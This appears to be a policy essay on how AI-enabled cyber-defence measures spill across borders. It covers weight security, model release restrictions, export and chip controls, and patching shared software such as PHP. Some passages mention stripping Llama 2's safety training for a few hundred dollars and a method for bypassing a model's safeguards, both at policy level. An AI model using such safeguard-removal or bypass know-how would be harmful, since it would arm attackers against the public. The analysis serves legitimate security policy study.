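According to Jervis, how dangerous the dilemma is depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which Jervis puts partly in terms of money: does a state have to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack? The other is whether a state preparing to defend itself looks different from one preparing to attack. Together, these give four possible situations:

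| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look the same | Most dangerous: arms races and reasons to strike first | A dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel secure |
| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but attack is possible; rivals get some warning | Safest: each side can protect itself without alarming the other |

States' beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage can matter as much as which one actually does. In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but most European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known defense was stronger, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

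Jervis wrote about armies, ships and missiles, but the question of whether a defence could also serve as a weapon applies to AI too. A fort can't be used to invade anyone because it can't move. Similarly, installing software updates, keeping spare equipment and training staff to run a power station by hand don't give a country access to anyone else's computers. Testing domestic models before release should also cause little alarm abroad, provided the government doesn't use the tests to pick out hacking tools for itself.

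Using AI to search for software flaws is much easier to misread as preparation for an attack. A government can repair the flaws it finds or use them to break into a rival's systems, and outsiders can't see which it intends. If it stockpiles flaws instead of reporting them, rivals have good reason to suspect it plans to attack. Watching hackers from inside their own networks can raise the same suspicion, because a country has to break into those networks first and could do damage once inside. A programme to build the world's most powerful model for defence is perhaps the most alarming, because a rival will expect the model to be good at attack as well and may race to build its own.

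Even a purely defensive measure can alarm a rival that relies on being able to strike back. The United States and the Soviet Union each deterred the other by threatening to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Strengthening missile sites was harmless in this respect, because it helped the missiles survive an attack without making it easier to start one. But defending cities was a threat, because a country whose people were safe from retaliation would no longer be deterred from striking first. A defence can also free a country to attack somebody else. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that central European countries would change their foreign policies once German fortifications could keep France out.

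### Hardening a power grid

Suppose a country uses AI to harden its power grid. The grid operator has one model search the control software for flaws and another watch for intruders and cut off the parts of the network they have entered. The country shares power lines and a control network with a neighbour, and has a rival overseas. An analyst could check the plan for these signs:

| Effect abroad | Signs to look for | The power grid |
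|---|---|---|
| Protects | The danger spreads from country to country; foreigners can use the same repairs; the measure gets attackers arrested | An intruder in this grid could reach the neighbour's, so the neighbour is safer |
| Displaces | Attackers can see who has protection, and another country's systems would suit them as well | Criminals seeking a ransom may turn to power companies in other countries |
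| Alarms | The same tools work for attack; a military or spy agency runs them in secret; the country could strike others with less fear of retaliation | The flaw search could also find ways into the rival's grid |

The neighbour probably gains, and the contagion model suggests that the two countries should harden their grids together if either finds it too expensive to do alone. But if the AI model cuts the shared lines whenever it detects a possible intrusion, it could protect the first country while leaving the neighbour without power. The analyst should therefore check what the AI model does in an emergency.

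Power companies further away may be worse off, depending on who the attackers are. A gang that wants money can get it from almost any power company, so it may attack those instead. A hostile government that wants to cut off power in one country has no reason to attack another country's grid. It is more likely to attack the same country's water supply or hospitals, so the danger stays in that country.

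The measure could make the rival either safer or less safe. If the rival was relying on its ability to disrupt the grid in a war, it loses some of its power to deter an attack, though a nuclear power would still have much stronger threats. But Jervis observes that a state that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. A country that knows its grid will hold can take a day to find out whether a blackout was an attack or an accident, which makes the rival safer too.

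The government can influence some of this. If it leaves the work to the civilian operator and reports the flaws to the companies that make the control software, power companies abroad can install the same repairs. The gangs then have fewer easy targets to move on to, and the rival can see the government giving up flaws it might have used in an attack.

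## Measures that stop powerful models from spreading

An AI model that can help a power grid's operator find flaws in its control software can help a criminal gang find them too. Governments and companies therefore try to keep the most capable models away from people who would misuse them. Someone who wants such a model can steal it, sign up to use it, train another model on its answers, download one with open weights, or buy the chips to build one. Each route needs its own countermeasure, which stops a different set of people.

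*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for these measures without assuming that countries trust each other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat the most dangerous AI models the same way. They mainly want to keep the models from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which threats of retaliation may not deter. They expect the measures only to delay such groups, giving governments time to make infrastructure harder to attack.

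### Protecting the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer knowing. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey, described removing the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars. A thief could do the same to a stolen model.

Developers protect weights by limiting which employees can reach them, checking those employees' backgrounds and paying experts to try to break in. Jeffrey, who runs the research group Palisade, described five levels of security:

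| Level | Whom it stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals attacking at random |
| 2 | Most opportunistic criminals, such as ransomware gangs |
| 3 | Well-resourced groups that don't work for a state |
| 4 | Less skilled states, and top states that have other priorities |
| 5 | Top states that badly want the model |

Jeffrey guessed that most AI companies were then between Levels 2 and 3. That guess is nearly three years old and a poor guide to security today, but the thefts Jeffrey described show what the levels mean in practice. In 2022, a loosely organised group called Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chip company Nvidia just by tricking people. Level 3 should stop a group like that. Chinese state hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into some of the less secure companies that worked on it, so an AI developer's suppliers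 may need protection too.

A developer has commercial reasons to reach Level 3, and perhaps Level 4. Level 5 might take five years of research and, by Jeffrey's rough estimate, a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid for it would therefore fall behind one that didn't. A government that wants Level 5 would probably have to pay for it or require all its developers to reach it.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against trying to make American AI companies secure enough to keep out a superpower. They would settle for security that stops well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most of these companies, and many of their coworkers would have trouble passing government vetting. Dismissing all these people would send talent abroad. The more modest security would protect potential victims in every country, and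 abroad it would mainly hinder criminals.

Jeffrey worries more about states, because a government desperate enough to steal a model may also use it carelessly. Criminals could then steal the model from a government that guarded it badly, so it may not be enough for developers to protect their models only against criminals.

### The withholding of Mythos

A developer that keeps its weights safe still has to decide who may use the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The reason, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page about a later version, is that people could use models this capable in cybersecurity and biology to create cyberattacks or dangerous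 weapons.

Anthropic also wanted to give defenders a head start. Its Project Glasswing programme gave model access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, but most countries still had few or no participants.

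Foreign defenders benefited even without access to Mythos, because attackers didn't have it either and everyone could install the partners' repairs to widely used software. But many organisations also run software written only for them. A tax office in a country outside the programme, for example, couldn't use Mythos to check its own system, and the partners were unlikely to check it either.

On 9 June, less than three months after withholding Mythos, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A small group of vetted organisations got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic now limited what most people could use a model of this class for, rather than who could use one at all.

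Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In a later statement carried by MLex (2026), Anthropic attributed the method to researchers at Amazon.

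Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the method, which turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws. It found that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. If so, the order took almost nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it accepted that somebody would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. A government might reasonably doubt whether a model should depend on safeguards that its developer expects to fail.

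The government restored access to Americans first. GovConWire reported that Mythos 5 went back to a limited group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. By 1 July, the government had lifted the controls on both models, but Anthropic still had to work out with the government when Glasswing's foreign partners would get Mythos 5 back. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and doesn't describe the offer as limited to American ones. Still, a foreign power company that builds its defences around such a model could lose it overnight without being told why.

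### Who decides on release in the United States

Officially, developers decide who gets their models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, setting up a voluntary process. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners with the government. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for releasing models.

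In practice, the government has had more control. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved the wider launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could treat a request as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, although the two institutes are on different sides of American politics.

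A company needs the government's help to fully test whether its model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, because much of what experts know about these weapons is classified, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. But other countries can rely on American testing only if they know what it covers. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a country like Britain, which helped to test Fable's safeguards, might have to wait until a model is released to find out how dangerous it is.

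The testers may also be less independent than they were. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were informally reporting to a White House office. This may make it harder for foreign governments to tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or for political or commercial reasons.

### Training on a model's answers

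A rival developer can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing it, through a method called distillation. The developer sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Protecting the weights doesn't prevent this, because the rival needs only ordinary user access, whether through one account or a few thousand.

Developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, limiting how much each can use the model, and closing accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Safeguards that block dangerous answers also help, since a rival can't copy answers it never receives. But safeguards don't block ordinary programming answers, so a rival can collect as many of those as it can pay for, and a model that learns to program well from them will also be better at hacking.

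These measures stop rival companies rather than criminals, who seldom train models themselves. The country that adopts them gains a longer commercial lead. People abroad gain mainly if the rival would have published the weights of its copy, because anyone, including criminals, could then have downloaded it. The measures hurt, among others, researchers in smaller countries who want to train a cheap model for their own language on a better model's answers.

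The American and Chinese governments both treat copying as a security matter. The June executive order made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials and companies discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. It is hard to say how long such measures delay a rival, because a rival that can't copy an ability may still develop it independently.

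### Open weights and Chinese rules

Restricting open-weight release keeps powerful models from more people than any of the other measures, since anyone can download open weights anonymously. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match an expert virologist. They think public release of such a model may be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use it to make a biological weapon.

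China now makes the most important decisions about open weights. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was priced well below comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* quotes a former White House adviser, now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still allowed it.

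Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that they hadn't yet decided how to balance the two. Some observers concluded from President Xi Jinping's call for openness, in a speech the day after K3's introduction, that China had chosen open weights whatever the risks. Webster notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable.

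On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft, which was open for comment until 15 November, treats different ways of exporting a model differently:

| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment in the draft |
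|---|---|
| Use through a website, app or other online service | Not covered |
| Weights or methods that are already public | Not covered |
| New open-source releases | Simplified licensing |
| "Important" large models | Restricted |
| Core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data | Prohibited |

The last two rows come from *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Certain exporters had to register from the day of the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported on 24 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered for open releases and overseas licensing.

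The draft leaves online services alone, which makes sense for safety because a company that runs the model itself can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker. Simplifying licensing for open-source releases makes less sense, because nobody can reverse them. The prohibited category seems to depend on a model's training data rather than its capabilities, so a model trained on ordinary public data could be excellent at hacking and still fall outside it. The draft does give Beijing the means to restrict such a model. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

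If China closed its best models, potential victims of attack everywhere, including in China, would benefit. Chinese companies would lose much of their appeal abroad, and foreign start-ups and research institutions that rely on the models would be hurt even more.

Just Security suggests that the United States instead allow any model, Chinese or not, onto the American market if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. That would give developers who want American customers a reason to make their models safer. But a criminal can download a model that failed the tests, or remove the safeguards from one that passed, so the tests would mostly protect lawful users from unsafe models rather than from attackers.

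### Chips

Models trained with more computing power are usually more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between computing power and capability. The chips that supply this power are physical objects made by a few companies, so a government can control them more easily than it can control ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers to get a licence for each high-end chip and report every resale. A chip could also estimate which country it is in by measuring how long signals take to reach it from known places, and switch itself off if it isn't allowed there.

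These measures mainly aim to keep chips from terrorists and pariah states, but the existing American controls are aimed largely at China. The controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, according to AsiaOne, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at a conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese engineers consider Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best. Chinese companies therefore still train their best models largely on foreign chips, which they use through partners outside China. Chips that report their location wouldn't prevent this, because they would be where their licences allow them to be.

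Few criminal groups could afford to train a frontier model, but they would need chips even to run one. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when stored at half a byte each. That would fill the memory of about 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A criminal group is more likely to rent these chips than to smuggle them, so checks on data centres' customers may do more to stop it than checks at the border.

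Chip controls therefore mainly slow a rival state. The country that imposes them gains a longer lead, and others gain some safety if dangerous abilities take longer to reach the public. However, the Jamestown Foundation describes China's support for open weights as partly a hedge against the American controls. If the controls delay Chinese models by a few months but make China more eager to publish them, people in other countries could be in more danger. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, so it is uncertain whether they make other countries safer or less safe.

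### Safety arbitrage

Attackers don't care which country a model comes from. If American companies guard their models well, an attacker can use a less guarded one from somewhere else. This is safety arbitrage, and it limits what any one country can achieve. Suppose that the world's most capable model has a hacking ability of 90, and the best open-weight model, from another country, has 70. Safeguards reduce what attackers can get from the first model, but not from the second:

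| | Attackers get from the leading model | Attackers get from the best open model | Best they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| The leader adds safeguards | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| The leader adds stricter safeguards | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| The leader adds safeguards and the other country holds back its best open model | 30 | 50 | 50 |

The leader's first safeguards are worth 20, the gap between the two models. Stricter safeguards add no further benefit and inconvenience honest users. Once the open model reaches 90, even the first safeguards are worth nothing.

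Some attackers will try only the chatbot they already know, and others can't run a large model. But Britain's cyber agency found attackers using cheap open models this autumn, so at least some do look for alternatives.

How long a restriction protects people therefore depends on how quickly open models catch up. If the Singapore Consensus's range of 3 to 12 months holds for hacking, an open model should match Mythos Preview's April 2026 hacking ability between July 2026 and April 2027. K3 arrived early in this period, but its high ranking on general benchmarks doesn't prove that it can hack as well as Mythos Preview.

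Defenders use up some or all of the lag finding flaws, repairing them and installing the repairs. If this takes seven months, a twelve-month lag lets them finish five months before attackers get an equally good model. With a three-month lag, attackers have such a model for four months before the last hospital installs the repairs.

Abilities can also spread between one company's models. In Anthropic's tests of whether a model can rediscover known software flaws, Opus 5.5, which isn't one of its restricted Mythos models, scored 81.3% without safeguards. The restricted Mythos 5.1 had scored 78.3%. Withholding one model protects people only if the developer also guards its other models when they catch up. If all models keep improving, attackers will be able to do more each year even while open models stay a year behind.

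### Do the restrictions do more harm than good?

One objection is that restriction takes tools from defenders, especially in poorer countries, while attackers use other tools. Developers can reply that guarded versions remain available to everyone and that vetted defenders can get more access. Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving researchers with a legitimate need access to dangerous abilities after checking who they are. But a large bank is easier to check than a small clinic, and the events of June showed that foreigners can lose even the guarded version. Customers who ran an open Chinese model on their own computers kept their access. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits could send foreign buyers to Chinese developers. Some of those buyers would then use models with weaker safeguards.

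The harm varies among poor countries. A hospital with no security staff gains little from downloading a powerful model and much more from automatic updates, which it can get without the model. Restriction does more harm in a country that has skilled engineers but no organisations with vetted access. The leading countries could cheaply reduce that harm by vetting at least one capable team in each such country and letting those teams keep their access during an emergency suspension.

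Critics argue that chip controls serve rivalry more than safety and make cooperation harder. There is some evidence for this. A Chinese professor quoted by Global Times defended China's new export controls partly by complaining that certain countries were restricting Chinese research. But China's commerce ministry called the changes routine and denied that they targeted anyone, so the American controls may be more of a justification for China's controls than a cause of them. The American controls also didn't stop the two governments from agreeing in September to set up a dialogue on AI.

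Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States tracks its chips as carefully as uranium, China will do the same. China might well help keep chips from terrorists, whom it also fears, but it has no reason to help run a tracking system that mainly slows its own companies. A government that wants China's help would need to keep efforts to stop terrorists separate from efforts to slow Chinese companies.

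Better weight security could also speed up the race to build powerful AI, because it makes winning more valuable. Suppose being the only country with a very powerful model is worth 100, both countries having one is worth 50 to each, and being without one while the rival has it is worth 0. If the loser has an 80% chance of stealing the model, the winner can expect 60 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50) and the loser 40 (0.8 × 50), so winning is worth 20 more than losing. If security cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the winner can expect 95 and the loser 5, and the difference rises to 90.

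On the other hand, protecting a model from theft lets the leader use part of its lead for testing, since it would have no lead if a rival could copy the model at any time. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the leader would use the time for testing.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security that stops criminals but not superpowers, which would avoid most of this problem. It would barely change a rival state's chance of stealing the model, and so would add little to the prize for winning. They also expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country lasting dominance, and think that trying to secure such a project against superpowers would increase the danger. But Jeffrey's worry still applies, because any top state that wanted the model badly enough could still steal it, including one that would use it carelessly.

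## Measures that repair shared software and infrastructure

Keeping a powerful model away from attackers only delays them. During that delay, someone still has to repair the software that attackers would otherwise break into, and much of that software runs in every country.

A fix to widely used software is close to a pure global public good. When the maintainers of a free program publish a repaired version, a clinic in Peru can download it without leaving any less for a bank in Norway, and nobody can easily keep it from either of them. If the clinic installs it, its neighbours gain too, as in the contagion model. But the seller of a commercial program can reserve a fix for paying customers.

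### One flaw in PHP

PHP is a programming language used by more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, reports that PHP's maintainers repaired two critical flaws in October 2026, both more than a decade old. One of them let an attacker without a password run code on a web server. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, explains that this could happen before any of the website's own code ran, so being careful did not protect website owners.

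The German government's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a two-month audit of PHP's code in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says the budget covered only the most critical parts. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) links an audit, apparently this one, to the discovery of one of the two flaws. If so, German public money helped find a flaw that threatened websites worldwide.

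Nobody was safer yet, because PHP's maintainers couldn't agree on a repair. Each option risked breaking websites, slowing them down or forcing changes to third-party add-ons. The few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, later called this "a structural failure".

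On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif privately reported both flaws, and fixing them became the foundation's top priority. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. Since four teams had found them, a criminal group with similar tools might have too, so websites everywhere were at risk while the maintainers worked on fixes.

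The maintainers gave the patch in advance to distributors, the companies that package PHP for their own customers, and planned to release it to everyone on 22 October. News of the flaws leaked in the last two days, when Calif published a demonstration video by mistake and screenshots of an anonymous post spread. The flaws were serious, as rumoured, but Daubois says most of the details in the rumours were wrong and the temporary protection that worked was left out. The maintainers brought the release forward to 21 October.

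Even then, one distributor, Chainguard, published repaired software a few hours before everyone else. This protected its customers, but attackers could study the repair while other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive justified publishing early by citing reports that attacks had already begun. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up. However, Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), though an attempt doesn't prove that the attackers had a working method. A government that used advance notice to repair its own ministries' software first would put other countries in the same position as those waiting PHP users.

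Once the patch was public, people in other countries could install it as soon as anyone else. Attackers could also study it, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity by attackers soon after the release. Many operators spent release day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By the end of the month, Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

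The patch did not cover versions older than PHP 8.2, which the maintainers no longer support. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

### More flaws than people can fix

The PHP emergency involved two flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported that the number recorded in all software in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had counted 93,450 by about 9 November. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, which the news site Krebs on Security reported was more than in any earlier full year. The research group Epoch AI found that the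 monthly number of serious flaws rose far above its previous record after Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

Most of the recorded flaws existed before anyone found them, so the increase doesn't mean that software has become worse. Clubic also reported that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but because the total has doubled, so has the number exploited.

Project Glasswing offers the best public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw. Besides giving partners access to its restricted models, Anthropic uses the models itself to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The public can follow only this second part. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out, fixes that partners such as Microsoft make quietly in their own products don't appear in it. The May figures below come from Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security,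 and from the news site The Decoder. The November ones come from Anthropic's public dashboard:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports, although some reports are mistaken and need no patch.

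Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, gives an even lower figure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites his count of 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported, which means about 4% were fixed. The figures differ mostly because Garrity counted only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, whereas the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch.

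The trend also depends on the measure. Garrity found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November and concluded that fixing had stalled. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had put the dashboard's number of patched flaws at 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers patched another 208. Garrity also took a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so neither is neutral. By either count, maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

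Part of the trouble is that AI has made it easier to search for flaws, but people still have to check and repair them. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them. But of the 5,087 reports that reached maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, in some cases because the maintainers asked to see everything, and these may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that were public by early November, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited assessment. Claude, Anthropic's model, also overstated how serious flaws were. It rated 91.5% of one set as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

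Sending an unchecked report of a software flaw takes the finder almost no effort, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, loses hours to it. The Decoder reported in May that several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix. A government that paid for a huge search for flaws but left the checking and repairs to volunteers could therefore delay fixes for more important flaws.

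Garrity also doubts that the flaws were ever very dangerous, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. But attackers may also have exploited so few because maintainers repaired the flaws in time, which is the programme's purpose.

### Patches and late installers

A patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can compare the repaired program with the old one to find the flaw. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that an accurately labelled fix in public code reveals the flaw before users can install it.

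Suppose that attackers can use a flaw two days after a patch for it comes out. If nobody publishes a patch, they find the flaw themselves after an average of 1,000 days, or 100 days if they have good AI tools, and then go on using it. With these invented figures, attackers could break into each operator's system on this many days over five years:

| When the operator installs a patch | No patch, slow attackers | No patch, fast attackers | Patch published |
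|---|---|---|---|
| After a week | 986 | 1,725 | 5 |
| After 90 days | 986 | 1,725 | 88 |
| Never | 986 | 1,725 | 1,823 |

Publishing a patch helps everyone who eventually installs it, especially those who install it quickly. An operator that never installs it is worse off than if nobody had published anything. A repair can therefore have a positive spillover on one country and a negative one on another, depending on how well each maintains its computers. The harm to those who never install the patch is much larger when attackers are slow (837 more days) than when they are fast (98 more days), because fast attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. As AI speeds up attackers, keeping flaws secret does less to protect systems that are never patched.

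From January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 30 days, down from 90, to repair a serious flaw before Anthropic shares details publicly. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, which may not be long enough for many users to install the patch. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October that organisations typically take three months to patch a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

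Delays in fixing software mattered more this autumn, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the FBI both warned of AI-assisted attacks. The British agency found that attackers were using old weaknesses, which suggests that many victims needed help installing existing fixes more than they needed someone to find new flaws.

Poor countries can gain a great deal from the same repairs if they have people to install them. Anthropic's published list includes a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, free software that health ministries in dozens of lower-income countries use to track disease. A patch for DHIS2 helps those countries but does little for hospitals in California. Where one engineer maintains a country's whole system, however, the patch may not be installed until that engineer has time.

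### Who hears first

Some people have to know about a flaw before the public does so they can prepare a patch, but each additional person told makes a leak more likely. If each organisation told in advance has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Maintainers therefore give early warning to only a small group, usually large distributors and security companies. In the PHP case, operators got the patch at release if their distributor was in that group and had prepared an update, while those that built their own copy of PHP had to start that day. Glasswing gives its members a different kind of early warning, since they can search their own software with a restricted model before attackers have one as good. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still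 the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged the project with another programme in October and now offers three tiers of access. Most small hospitals and city governments will learn about a flaw when everyone else does, whichever country they are in.

Sharing warnings between rivals is riskier. Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it publishes fixes, so that their products can detect attacks from the start. In July 2025, hackers linked to China exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software at about the time the first patches came out, and some researchers suspected a leak from this programme. Microsoft then stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members now get only a written description, when the patch comes out. The change gives a hostile agency less help in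 building an attack, but it somewhat delays protection for those members' customers.

It is much safer to announce only that a security release is coming and on what day. The PHP Foundation's guide allows this as long as the announcement doesn't name the affected component, the symptom or the versions. A ministry in any country can then have staff ready, and attackers learn almost nothing that helps them find the flaw.

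### The CVE catalogue

When a maintainer in Sweden warns a hospital in Brazil about a flaw, both need to know they mean the same one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known flaw a number. One of the PHP flaws, for example, is CVE-2026-109618. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the catalogue since 1999, and the US government pays for it. Anyone can use it for free.

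The United States has good reason to fund the catalogue even though foreigners also benefit, because its own agencies and companies use it to decide what to repair. Serving another foreign user adds almost nothing to the cost. Other governments had little reason to contribute while the United States was paying.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear on 15 April 2025, when MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its government contract would run out the next day. Without new money, the numbering of new flaws could have stopped, and security teams around the world would have had to match warnings by hand. At the last moment, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract by 11 months. The catalogue has survived, as VulnCheck's count for 2026 shows. But the scare showed that a budget decision in one country can end a good that the country is glad to provide, even when the good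 is worth as much to it as before.

Some board members responded by setting up a foundation that could take over the catalogue and fund it from several sources. In May 2025, the European Union opened its own flaw database, which it had been planning before the scare. A second database is a useful backup, but if each power numbers flaws in its own way, defenders lose the common names that made the catalogue valuable. Other governments would get more for their money by helping to pay for one numbering system and keeping full copies of the records.

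### Flaws that governments keep

A government that discovers a software flaw can also keep it secret and use it to break into computers for spying, policing or war. Everyone who runs the software then stays vulnerable, including the government's own citizens.

In the United States, officials from several departments decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter, which the White House published in 2017, says that disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. Under the charter, officials consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. They consider foreigners mainly by asking how US relations would suffer if other countries learned that Washington had known about the flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) said in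 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws in products made or used in the United States that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

Suppose a government gains 30 from keeping a software flaw secret, and there is a 20% chance that criminals will get hold of the flaw and do 100 of damage at home and 900 abroad. The government expects to lose 20 at home (0.2 × 100), which is less than the 30 it gains, so it keeps the flaw secret. The expected damage worldwide is 200.

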